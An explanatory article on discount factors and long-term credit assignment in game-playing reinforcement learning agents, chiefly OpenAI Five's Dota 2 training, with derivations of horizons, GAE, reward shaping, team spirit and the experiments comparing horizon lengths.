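# Long discount horizons in game-playing agents: OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Go engines

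## What is a discount horizon, and how can an agent learn from rewards it has not yet seen?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions with better results become more likely. Between 2016 and 2019 this method produced agents that played at professional level or above in games long treated as tests of strategy. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the world champion at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, reached professional level in StarCraft II, a real-time war game. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, OpenAI's team of five neural networks, beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base.

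In all three games, many steps can separate a decision from its result. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that a typical Dota 2 game lasts 45 minutes, in which their agent acts about 20,000 times; a game of Go lasts around 150 moves. The learning algorithm has to identify which of these actions decided the game, a task researchers call the credit assignment problem. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trace the problem to 1940s psychology, where it was called the distal reward problem.

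### Returns and discounting

A few terms recur in everything that follows. The policy is the part of an agent that chooses actions: it takes in what the agent observes and gives each available action a probability. An episode is one complete game or task, after which the environment resets and no reward carries over. The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

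Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. Suppose an agent can take 2 points now or 10 points three steps from now. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the agent should wait. With γ = 0.5, it is worth only 1.25, so the agent should take the 2 points. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward's weight at all.

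Discount factors near 1 are hard to read. The numbers 0.9993 and 0.9998 look almost the same, but the second stretches over three and a half times as much future as the first. It helps to convert them into time. If one step lasts T seconds, the discount horizon is

H = T / (1 − γ).

The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … sum to 1/(1 − γ), so H is the length of time that, at full weight, would count as much as the whole discounted future. When γ is close to 1, a reward delayed by t seconds has a weight of very nearly e^(−t/H). This is about 37% at t = H, 14% at 2H and 5% at 3H, so rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight falls quickly.

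Some authors prefer the half-life, the delay at which the weight has fallen to one half. It equals H × ln 2, or about 0.69 H, so comparing a half-life in one document with a horizon in another gives an error of a factor of 1.44. OpenAI (2018) used half-lives in its first post about OpenAI Five. With steps of 0.133 seconds, γ = 0.998 gives a horizon of 67 seconds and a half-life of 46 seconds, which matches the post. At γ = 0.9997, the horizon is 444 seconds and the half-life is a little over five minutes. According to the same post, the longest half-life was half a second in the paper that introduced PPO, the learning algorithm behind OpenAI Five, and 4.4 seconds in the paper on Rainbow, an agent for Atari games.

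Early in a Dota 2 game, the reward for winning may be 40 minutes away, or about 18,000 steps of 0.133 seconds each.

| Discount horizon | γ | Half-life | Weight of a reward 40 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 0.99926 | 2 min 5 s | 0.000002 |
| 360 seconds | 0.99963 | 4 min 10 s | 0.001 |
| 840 seconds | 0.99984 | 9 min 42 s | 0.06 |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 41 min 35 s | 0.51 |

How much these weights matter depends on what other rewards the agent can get. Suppose a win is worth 1 and the designers have added a shaped reward, an extra reward for an intermediate achievement, of 0.01 for picking up some gold. At a horizon of 180 seconds, the gold is worth about 6,000 times as much as the distant win. At 840 seconds, the win is worth nearly six times as much as the gold. If the win is the only reward in the game, a short horizon matters less, because a win weighted at two millionths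 is still better than a loss weighted the same, though a neural network's errors can easily hide such a small difference. The win's weight also grows as the game goes on, and five minutes before the end it is 19% even at the 180-second horizon.

### Learning from a prediction

An agent cannot compute the return in the middle of a game, because most of the rewards have not arrived yet. The standard solution is to learn a value function, which predicts the return from the current situation. Researchers call this function a value network in Go programs and a critic when it helps to train a policy.

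The most direct way to train a value function is the Monte Carlo method: play the episode to the end, add up the rewards and correct every prediction made along the way. The alternative is bootstrapping, which uses the value function's own later prediction as the training target for an earlier one. Methods that bootstrap are called temporal-difference (TD) learning.

For example, suppose a game passes through three positions, A, B and C. The move from C wins and earns a reward of 1, and no other move earns a reward. γ is 0.9, and every position starts with a value of 0. After each move, the learner sets the value of the position it just left to the reward it received plus 0.9 times the current value of the position it reached.

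| After game | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first game only C's value changes, because only C is next to a reward. In the second game the move from B leads to C, which the learner already rates at 1, so B rises to 0.9. In the third game A rises to 0.81. The final values of C, B and A are 1, γ and γ², so earlier positions gain value from the win through bootstrapping, but that value is still discounted. Real learners move each value only a small part of the way to its target, and in games that the agent sometimes loses, the values settle at averages.

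Suppose the agent then tries a new opening, D, which leads to B, but the game is stopped before it ends. The learner can still set the value of D to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it learns from the game without seeing a result. However, any error in the value of B carries over to the value of D.

Berner and colleagues did this when they trained a small extra network to predict whether OpenAI Five would win. The training data comes in short segments of unfinished games, most of which don't contain the result. If a segment includes the end of the game, its label is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Otherwise the label is the network's own prediction at the segment's last moment. Over many games, the true results spread back to the predictions for the opening minutes, as the win did in the toy game.

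Bootstrapping lets an agent start learning before a long game ends, and a prediction is much less noisy than a single result. But the case for it is less settled than older textbooks suggest. *TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) compared TD learning, which bootstraps, with Monte Carlo estimates in deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. The test environments were designed to vary how rare and how delayed the rewards were. TD learning did better than Monte Carlo estimates with an infinite horizon, as the classic results say it should, but it had no such advantage over Monte Carlo estimates with a finite horizon, even when rewards were sparse or delayed. Some of the benefit that people credit to bootstrapping may therefore come from not summing over the whole noisy future.

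### How long to trust what actually happened

The toy game also shows that one-step bootstrapping can be slow. Credit for the win moved back one position per game. At that rate, it would take 20,000 games to reach the first action of a 20,000-step game, unless the network generalised between similar positions. Monte Carlo learning would have corrected the values of A, B and C after the first game. Most practical systems combine the two methods, and a parameter called λ (lambda), again between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

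TD(λ) applies this to value functions. It adds eligibility traces to ordinary TD learning to speed it up, as *An Empirical Evaluation of True Online TD(λ)* (2015) explains. The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* describe a trace as a short-term, fading memory. The agent marks each position it visits and multiplies every mark by γλ at each step. When something unexpected happens, the agent corrects its value estimates for all marked positions, with the largest corrections going to the most recent ones.

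Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed, does the analogous thing for policies. To improve a policy one wants to know the advantage of an action: how much better it turned out than the policy's average behaviour in that situation. The building block is the TD error,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where V(sₜ) is the value function's prediction in situation sₜ. It measures how far one step of play has changed the forecast. If the agent blunders and the forecast drops from 0.6 to 0.4 with no reward on the way, the error is about −0.2. GAE adds up the errors that follow an action, with shrinking weights:

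Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0 only the first term remains, and the learner relies on the value function after a single step. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the discounted sum of the rewards actually received minus the initial prediction. In the first toy game, where the only surprise is the win at the end, the move from A gets an advantage of 0 with λ = 0, 0.73 with λ = 0.95, and 0.81 with λ = 1.

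The discount factor γ and λ appear as a product, but they have different effects. A γ below 1 distorts the learning signal relative to the undiscounted goal even if the value function is perfect, while a λ below 1 distorts it only where the value function is wrong. Schulman and colleagues suggest that this is probably why the best λ in their experiments was lower than the best γ. But setting λ to 0 gave them too much bias and poor results.

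OpenAI Five used λ = 0.95, which corresponds to a span of 1/(1 − λ) = 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds of play. A discount horizon of 180 seconds covers 1,350 steps. The agent therefore judges an action mostly by the rewards and forecast changes of the next few seconds, and events minutes later can affect that judgement only through the value function. If the value function is good, a move that will lose the game in half an hour lowers the forecast at once, so the agent can learn from the mistake before the loss. The agent quickly learns the wrong lesson if the forecast is poor.

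### Why discount at all?

Discounting away most of the weight of a win seems perverse when the aim is to win. The reasons for doing it in games are practical. Discounting also has a mathematical use in tasks that never end, where an undiscounted sum of rewards can be infinite, but this doesn't apply to games because they end.

The main reason to discount rewards is to reduce variance, the amount by which returns scatter from game to game. The outcome of a match depends on luck and on thousands of actions besides the one under examination. In a rough model where every step adds an independent random reward with a variance of 1, the undiscounted return over 20,000 steps has a variance of 20,000. With a horizon of 180 seconds, the variance is about 675, roughly thirty times less. Schulman and colleagues say explicitly that they discount for this reason. Their problem is undiscounted and they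 score their agents on total reward, so γ is only an adjustable part of the algorithm that lowers variance but adds some bias. The amount of bias depends on the task. Discounting drops effects that arrive much later than 1/(1 − γ) steps after an action, which does little harm if the action's influence has died out by then.

A long horizon can also make learning less stable, because bootstrapping passes errors from one value estimate to another, where they can compound. In the toy game, an overestimate of 0.2 at C becomes 0.18 at B and 0.16 at A. With γ = 1, it would stay at 0.2. A small error that recurs at every step can add up to 1/(1 − γ) times its size, a factor of 1,350 at a horizon of 180 seconds and 6,300 at 840 seconds.

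A short horizon can also make up for a shortage of data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the task's discount factor from the "guidance" discount factor used by the algorithm. They prove that, for several TD methods, lowering the guidance factor has the same effect as leaving it unchanged and adding a penalty on the square of the predicted values (with suitable changes to the reward scale and learning rate). The penalty discourages large predictions, which may reduce the effect of spurious errors, but it acts more weakly on situations that are rare in the data and not at all on those that never appear. In tests on 1,000 small random grid worlds with few samples, training at a lower discount factor gave clearly better estimates of the values at 0.99 than training at 0.99 did. An ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters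 did about as well in these worlds, so the benefit does not seem specific to discounting.

*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar benefit for agents that learn from a fixed dataset when it is small or covers the task poorly. An agent that can play almost unlimited games against itself has much more data to learn from, so it can probably tolerate a longer horizon.

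### Four lengths that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "long-horizon" agents tend to run together several quantities that can differ by orders of magnitude in the same system.

The task sets the length of an episode, which is about 45 minutes for a game of Dota 2. The designers choose the discount horizon, and for OpenAI Five they raised it from one minute to fourteen during training. A segment is the stretch of play sent for training in one batch, which for OpenAI Five is 256 steps, or 34 seconds. Its length is mostly an engineering choice. It has to be long compared with the 20-step span of λ, but it can be far shorter than the discount horizon because the value function estimates the rewards that come after the segment ends.

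The last length is how far ahead the agent plans, meaning how distant a consequence its choices can take into account, and no setting fixes it. Berner and colleagues call the discount horizon a "proxy" for the long-term credit assignment their agent can perform. The word is apt because an agent may fail to learn from delayed effects within its horizon if they are too rare or too noisy. Even when it does learn from them, it need not look ahead when it plays. A chess player can follow a memorised opening whose purpose emerges twenty moves later without calculating any of those moves, and a trained policy may likewise have learned to choose actions with delayed benefits without planning for them during play.

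An agent can also learn behaviour that lasts longer than its discount horizon. The simulated two-legged robots of Schulman and colleagues acted every hundredth of a second and learned best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995, a horizon of one to two seconds. They still learned to walk almost without falling in episodes of up to 20 seconds, because a robot that is always well balanced for the next two seconds keeps walking.

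A discount factor is a poor guide to what an agent wants, if it wants anything. It is a setting in the training algorithm that influences which behaviour gets reinforced, so it is some evidence of what the agent wants, but the finished policy maps observations to actions and need not represent γ at all. The line between discount and goal also depends partly on how the problem is written. Schulman and colleagues point out that one can turn a discounted problem into an undiscounted one by including the discount in the rewards, which then shrink over time. Training without a discount doesn't imply an unlimited horizon either. AlphaStar trained with γ = 1, which gives the result full weight from the first second of a match, but the return still stops at the end of the match and includes nothing that happens afterwards.

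## How did OpenAI Five come to weigh rewards many minutes ahead?

Two teams play Dota 2 on a square map with their bases in opposite corners, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building, called the ancient. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Heroes collect gold and experience, largely by killing the weak computer-controlled soldiers that march out of both bases, and spend the gold on items that make them stronger. A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Many decisions trade something now for something later. For instance, when five heroes gather to attack a tower, they give up the gold each could have collected elsewhere.

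OpenAI Five played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules handled some tasks, such as buying items. A neural network with about 159 million parameters made the other decisions, choosing an action for every hero each 0.133 seconds. Its central component was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries an internal state from step to step, so its output can depend on earlier observations. Each hero had its own copy of the network, with the same parameters but a separate internal state. The policy and the value function were two outputs of the same LSTM, so what the network learned to predict rewards could also help it choose actions.

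Berner and colleagues trained this network with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely, but limits how far a single update can move the policy. The agent learned entirely from self-play, with 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones so that it wouldn't forget how to beat earlier strategies. By its match against the world champions in April 2019, it had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, according to OpenAI (2019).

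The team trained OpenAI Five with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm at a very large scale and raised its discount factor as training went on. They had expected to need something like hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns routines of many steps and chooses among them, which shortens the chain between a decision and its result.

### From one minute to fourteen

In June 2018 OpenAI reported raising the discount factor, γ, from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthens the horizon from 67 to 444 seconds. Two later accounts put the final horizon at 840 seconds. Berner and colleagues report a rise from 60 to 840 seconds. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019), a study of what the trained network had learned about the future, gives γ as 1 − 1/6300. That is a horizon of 6,300 steps of 0.1333 seconds each, or 840 seconds.

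The June 2018 figures describe an earlier agent, as it stood on 6 June. Berner and colleagues date the start of the training run whose agent beat the champions to 30 June. The exact start is a little unclear, because OpenAI (2018) wrote in August that the parameters of that month's version had been in training since 9 June, through six major revisions, but both dates are later than 6 June. The lower ends of the two ranges may be the same setting, since a horizon of 60 seconds corresponds to γ = 0.99778, which rounds to 0.998.

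| Account | Agent | γ | Discount horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2018 | Version of 6 June 2018 | 0.998 to 0.9997 | 67 to 444 seconds |
| Berner and colleagues | Main run, June 2018 to April 2019 | 0.99778 to 0.99984 | 60 to 840 seconds |
| Raiman and colleagues | Trained OpenAI Five | 1 − 1/6300 | 840 seconds |
| Berner and colleagues | "Rerun", from May 2019 | 0.99926 to 0.99963 | 180 to 360 seconds |

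The team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch once the game version, the network and the code had stopped changing. They began raising its horizon after about 20 days. They planned to raise it further, to 840 seconds, but stopped the run before then.

In the main run, when the agent's improvement plateaued, the team changed a setting, usually gradually over one to three days. Berner and colleagues don't explain why the horizon in particular had to change slowly, but a possible reason is that lengthening it increases the return. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, the return is proportional to the horizon, so going from 60 to 840 seconds multiplies it by 14. After a sudden change, a value function trained to predict the old return would be wrong everywhere, as would the advantages calculated from it. A gradual change gives the value function time to adjust.

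The team had seen an abrupt change cause problems elsewhere in the project. When they gave the network control of "buyback", the option of paying to revive a dead hero, it at first used the option worse than the old hand-written rule had. The agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everybody misused buyback, and its skill dropped. The team avoided the problem by introducing the new action in a slowly growing share of games.

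A short horizon also makes sense early in training, because it keeps the variance of the returns low and a beginner has little use for distant rewards. Berner and colleagues say they expect long-horizon planning in highly skilled agents but not in agents starting from scratch. They therefore started their test of the horizon from a trained agent, and longer horizons raised its win rate.

Still, the team does not claim that the values in this schedule were optimal. They did not have the resources to test each change in a separate experiment, so they tested settings on the main run, keeping some and reversing others. Nobody trained a full-scale agent with an 840-second horizon from the start to see whether the gradual rise was necessary.

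### Learning from unfinished games

Raising γ doesn't give the learning algorithm any information about distant rewards, and OpenAI Five's training data contained very little.

Tens of thousands of processors ran the games at about half normal speed. After every 256 steps (34 seconds of game time, or about a minute of real time), each game's machine sent off a record of that segment and continued the same game, picking up newer parameters as they became available. A 45-minute game produced nearly 80 segments, and dozens of successive versions of the agent played parts of it. Up to 1,536 graphics processors sampled the segments at random and used them to adjust the parameters, in batches of up to three million steps.

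Each sample was only 16 steps long, or 2.1 seconds, which limited how the LSTM could learn to use its memory. Training a recurrent network involves tracing an error back through the network's earlier states to find which parameters contributed to it. Here the tracing stopped after 16 steps. The memory itself could last much longer, because the LSTM passed its state on throughout the game. But if remembering an enemy's position helped only a minute later, no error signal from that later moment could reach the step at which the network had to store the position. The network could learn to store it only if doing so also helped sooner, for example by immediately improving the forecast of future rewards.

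With λ = 0.95, the weight of the rewards the agent actually receives also falls quickly in the advantage estimate, to about 36% after 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds, and to below 5% after 8 seconds. (Berner and colleagues write the span of 20 steps as 1/λ, evidently a slip for 1/(1 − λ).) Cutting the game into segments therefore noticeably shortens the estimate only for actions in the last few seconds of a segment.

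How much of the future did a segment leave out? At a horizon of 840 seconds, the discount weight that lies more than 256 steps ahead, as a share of the total, is

γ²⁵⁶ = (1 − 1/6300)²⁵⁶ ≈ e^(−34/840) ≈ 0.96.

Even for an action at the start of a segment, 96% of the discount weight fell on rewards after the segment ended, and the share was higher for later actions. With the original 60-second horizon, the share for an action at the start was 57%. As the team lengthened the horizon and kept the segments the same length, the agent relied increasingly on its forecasts of later rewards.

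λ increases the dependence on predictions beyond 96%. The weights on observed rewards add up to 1/(1 − γλ), or about 20 steps, while the weights on the whole discounted future add up to 6,300 steps. Observed rewards therefore account for about 0.3% of the weight in an advantage estimate, and predictions supply nearly all the rest.

Suppose a hero stops collecting gold and joins four teammates, and 90 seconds later they destroy a tower. The reward for the tower arrives two or three segments after the decision. In the segment that contains the decision, the only change in reward is that the hero earns less gold than usual. The algorithm can still reinforce the decision if the value function has already learned that five heroes walking towards a weakly defended tower tend to earn a large reward soon. The value function's forecast then rises as the group forms, and the rise outweighs the missing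 gold. Otherwise, the algorithm discourages the decision.

The value function had to learn this by bootstrapping, working back from the falling tower to the approach and then to the gathering of the heroes. That takes a lot of repetition, and the team generated about 250 years of play per day, or nearly three million games' worth. The network's ability to treat similar situations alike presumably helped too, since few positions in Dota 2 recur exactly.

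Relying on a value function's forecasts biases learning if the function consistently misjudges some situations. Schulman and colleagues warn that a biased estimate can lead an algorithm to a poor solution however many samples it has, whereas a noisy one only requires more samples. OpenAI Five's success suggests that its value function was good enough over most of the game, but we can't tell from that success alone which distant effects it missed.

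### Why the team gave up on whole games

Early in the project, Berner and colleagues waited until each game ended and then trained on all of it. But a game at half speed can take up to two hours, and by the time the data arrived, the optimisers had taken thousands more steps, so the resulting updates were often useless or destructive.

Old data does so much damage because PPO improves a policy using games played by that same policy. How well an action turned out depends on what the agent did afterwards, so an old record may be misleading once the agent plays differently. An early attack might have been a mistake for a version that fought badly but a good move for the version that replaced it. PPO can handle only small differences between the policy that played the games and the one being trained.

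The team measured how closely the parameters that played the game had to match those the optimisers were updating. They numbered each published version of the parameters and defined staleness as the number of versions between the two. They then deliberately held data back in a queue. A delay of about eight versions slowed learning significantly, although it amounted to only a few minutes in a project lasting months. Their final design aimed for a staleness between zero and one.

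Reusing data did similar harm. When each sample was used two or three times on average, learning took about twice as long, and in a run where samples were used about six times, the agent seems to have got stuck below the level of a simple hand-written program. These tests covered only about the first week of training at a much smaller scale, mostly with one run per setting, so the exact thresholds may not hold for a strong agent. Still, it is clear enough that stale or reused data slows learning, and the whole-game data had been hours out of date.

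In another small test, a run that used only data from the current version learned about as much per update as the normal system but took nearly three times as long, because machines sat idle. Half-minute segments were a compromise that kept the data fresh and the processors busy.

### What the agent earned points for

Learning under this arrangement would have been much harder if the only reward had come at the end of the game. OpenAI Five instead received a shaped reward, which gave credit for many things that human players consider good. The team listed these at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes.

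| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on its position | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis, the prize for killing the monster Roshan | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero who gains it |
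| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |

A kill carries a penalty because it also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the team wanted to reduce the total reward. The listed reward for a win is surprisingly small. At 5 points, it is less than the reward for a barracks, and a hero earns slightly more by collecting 834 gold.

OpenAI then made the rewards zero-sum by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so any gain for one team is an equal loss for the other. The winners of a game thus receive 5 and the losers −5. The subtraction also removes the incentive for the two sides to cooperate in self-play, where one policy controls both. Otherwise, they could earn high rewards by leaving each other alone to collect gold for as long as possible.

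An agent rewarded for intermediate steps may pursue them at the expense of the goal. Schulman and colleagues describe a form of reward shaping that provably avoids this. The designer assigns a potential Φ to every situation and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to s′. An agent that gains something and loses it again then earns nothing on balance. Along any course of play the additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting point, so they cannot change which policy is best for the discounted return.

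Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on this idea but say that the guarantee doesn't hold. One reason, shown in the table, is that an agent keeps the reward for gold even after it spends or loses the gold, so it would collect more reward by repeatedly gaining and losing gold. In principle, then, the best policy for the shaped reward might not be the best policy for winning.

While debugging, a member of the team noticed that setting a particular group of 128 learned parameters to zero made the agent slightly stronger, so that it won about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. Its shaped reward stayed about the same even though it won more often, and Berner and colleagues think this is why training had not produced the improvement. They could not explain why zero should be a special value for those parameters.

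Training without shaping was nevertheless difficult. In the simpler one-against-one version of the game, OpenAI found that an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than one trained with shaping and ended up weaker, though still at the level of semi-professional players.

An agent also has to receive a reward during training before it can learn to pursue it. Roshan, the monster that guards the Aegis, easily killed the early agents, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they would already have learned to stay away. The team therefore gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that even weak agents sometimes killed it and collected the reward. All five heroes also tended to crowd together in one part of the map, which earned high rewards in the short run but left the gold elsewhere uncollected. To spread them out, the team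 assigned heroes to areas and penalized them 0.15 points per second for leaving. A later comparison suggested that the penalty had made little difference.

### Whose reward is it?

With five heroes, credit assignment has a second dimension. Besides working out which moment led to a reward, the algorithm has to work out which hero did. Berner and colleagues handled this with a setting they named team spirit, τ (tau), which mixes a hero's own reward ρᵢ with the team's average ρ̄:

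rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

If one hero earns 1 point and its teammates earn nothing, the hero keeps the whole point at τ = 0. At τ = 0.3, it receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. At τ = 1, each of the five heroes receives 0.2.

Only τ = 1 matches the real aim of winning as a team. But it also makes each hero's reward depend on what four others are doing, and this noise makes it hard for an unskilled agent to learn how to fight. In short comparison runs, agents with τ = 0 learned fastest at the very start, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. In the main run, τ went from 0.3 to 1.0, while for the June 2018 agent it had gone from 0 to 1. As with the horizon, training started with a narrow reward that was easy to learn from and widened it towards the true goal as the agent became more skilled.

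In Rerun, the agent became worse after it started using the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and can then be picked up by a teammate or an enemy. It improved again when OpenAI removed the item from the game. The main run didn't have this problem, and Berner and colleagues point out that OpenAI added the Rapier to that run only after team spirit had reached 1. They suspect that in Rerun, a valuable item changing hands made each hero's reward so erratic that the value function became unreliable. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits a system in which nearly all distant credit passes through the value function.

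### The same tower is worth less later on

The last adjustment concerns the clock. Heroes become far more powerful during a game. One that struggles to kill a single soldier in the opening minutes may later wipe out a whole group with one blow, so gold and experience come in much faster towards the end. Left alone, the large late rewards would have dominated learning, and the agent would have neglected its early play. The team therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

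0.6^(T / 10 minutes),

where T is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.36 after twenty and about 0.1 after forty-five. The network receives the game time as one of its inputs, so it can learn that the same tower pays less at minute 40 than at minute 10.

This scaling acts as a second discount. A factor of 0.6 every 600 seconds is the same as e^(−T/1175), because 600 / ln(1/0.6) ≈ 1,175. To an agent looking ahead from any point in the game, a shaped reward t seconds away shrinks by e^(−t/840) through the discount factor and by a further e^(−t/1175) through the scaling. The two rates add up:

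1/840 + 1/1175 ≈ 1/490.

For a reward of fixed size, such as the one for a tower, the effective horizon was therefore about 490 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. The scaling had little effect early in training, when it shortened a 60-second horizon to 57 seconds. Its effect would have been greatest with no discount at all, when it would still have limited the horizon for shaped rewards to 1,175 seconds, just under 20 minutes. The raw amounts of gold and experience, however, grow during the game, and the scaling exists to offset this growth, so the total reward available from them did not shrink as fast as the 490-second figure implies.

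The reward for winning kept the full 840-second horizon and became more important relative to other rewards as the game went on. A barracks was worth 6 points at the start and 0.6 at minute 45, while a win was worth 5 throughout.

The horizon and team spirit together determine how much weight a hero at minute 35 gives to a win its team can reach five minutes later. With a horizon of 60 seconds and team spirit of 0.3, where the main run started, the reward for that win weighs as much as the reward for picking up 44 gold now. With the final settings of 840 seconds and 1.0, it weighs as much as the reward for about 17,000 gold. The longer horizon accounts for a factor of about 100 in this increase, and the higher team spirit for a factor of just under four.

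## Did a longer horizon make OpenAI Five play better?

A horizon of 840 seconds gives a distant win more weight in training, but the agent plays better only if it can learn from rewards that arrive late and noisily. The best evidence that OpenAI Five did so is a single experiment by Berner and colleagues, in which longer horizons raised the agent's win rate, though the gains were smaller at the longest horizons. A later agent with a horizon less than half as long easily beat OpenAI Five. The matches against human teams are much weaker evidence that a longer horizon helped than they seem.

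### One agent retrained at several horizons

Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training copies of it at different horizons. One copy stayed at 180 seconds as a control, since more training tends to improve an agent. They then measured how often each copy beat the starting agent. Copies with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest horizons tested, which were 6 to 12 minutes.

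Berner and colleagues conclude that their training could assign credit accurately over long time scales and find actions that maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead. This goes a little further than the result, because a longer horizon raises the weight of all future rewards, even those only a few minutes away. A reward three minutes ahead has a weight of 37% at a horizon of 180 seconds and 78% at 720 seconds. The agent could have improved by giving more weight to these nearer rewards, without learning anything about events 12 minutes ahead.

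A longer horizon may also have helped by making winning count for more relative to gold and kills. Ten minutes before the end of a game, the reward for the win has a weight of under 4% at the 180-second horizon and 43% at 720 seconds. The test measured wins, so the versions with longer horizons were trained on a goal closer to the one being tested.

Lengthening the horizon changes the return that the value function has to predict, but hardly changes how much the observed rewards count in the advantage estimate. With λ at 0.95, γλ is 0.9493 for a horizon of 180 seconds and 0.9498 for 720 seconds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the value function could usefully predict a return spread over thousands of steps.

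The flattening at long horizons probably comes partly from the reward function, which also shrinks shaped rewards as the game goes on. For a reward of fixed size, discounting and this shrinkage together give an effective horizon of 156 seconds when the discount horizon is 180 seconds. Quadrupling the discount horizon to 720 seconds raises the effective horizon to 446 seconds, less than three times as long.

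The experiment started with one agent that was already skilled, so it doesn't show whether a 12-minute horizon would help a beginner. It also didn't test a horizon as long as the 14 minutes that the main training run eventually reached.

### Rerun got by with six minutes

The results of Rerun, an agent OpenAI trained from scratch after the game version and code had settled, suggest that the longest horizons were less important. Training took about two months and used about a fifth of the computing power OpenAI Five had used for the same part of training. Rerun's horizon rose only from 180 to 360 seconds, yet it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

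The team tracked both agents with TrueSkill, a rating based on game results. On their scale, random play scores 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger agent wins 80% of the time. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254.

| Day of Rerun's training | TrueSkill | Change that began on that day |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 210 | Team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 20 | 232 | Horizon from 180 to 360 seconds |
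| 33 | 245 | Smaller bonus for varied actions |
| 42 | 258 | Lower learning rate |

With a 180-second horizon, Rerun reached a rating of 232. This was far above random play but 22 points below OpenAI Five, and an agent that far behind almost always loses. Rerun overtook OpenAI Five only after its horizon had risen to 360 seconds. This is consistent with the retraining experiment, but it doesn't independently test the effect of the horizon, because Rerun might have kept improving at 180 seconds too.

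Berner and colleagues draw two different lessons from Rerun. In an appendix, they list lengthening the horizon from 360 to 840 seconds among changes that were "ultimately not important", because Rerun worked without it. In the main text, they expect Rerun would have kept improving, partly because its horizon had not yet reached OpenAI Five's final setting.

The two statements are compatible if "not important" means that an agent can reach OpenAI Five's level without the longer horizon, as Rerun did. Rerun might still have improved with a horizon of 840 seconds, but nobody continued training it at both settings and compared the results.

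Rerun also had other advantages that could have outweighed a shorter horizon. It had the full-sized network from the beginning, whereas OpenAI Five's LSTM started at half its final size. OpenAI Five had also gone through more than twenty rounds of "surgery", in which the team transferred its trained parameters to a changed network or a new version of the game. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun, which was trained from scratch. A longer horizon may therefore help even though Rerun won 98% of its games, if training from scratch helped more than the last few minutes of horizon.

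Lengthening the horizon from three minutes to six probably helped noticeably, and lengthening it from six to fourteen probably helped less, though how much less is unknown.

### Agents rewarded only for the result

Two other experiments tested how well the same kind of training copes when the only reward comes at the end of the game.

In a small-scale run of the five-player game, the team removed the shaped rewards and set the horizon to one hour. The agent reached a TrueSkill of 155. A hand-written program that can beat beginners but not amateurs scores between 100 and 105, so the agent beat it consistently. The agent needed far more games than a comparison agent with shaped rewards and a 180-second horizon.

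Berner and colleagues watched some of its games and thought it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. A likely reason for the weak opening is that a single result gives little information about any one of the thousands of actions in the opening, and the value function has to carry that result back through the entire game. Discounting can't be the main reason, because with a one-hour horizon, a win 45 minutes away still has a weight of 47%. The long horizon let the agent learn from the result, but the learning was still slow.

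This run doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the team changed the reward and the horizon together. To isolate it, the team would also have needed to train an agent rewarded only for winning at a 180-second horizon. At that horizon, a win 45 minutes away has about one three-millionth the weight of an immediate win.

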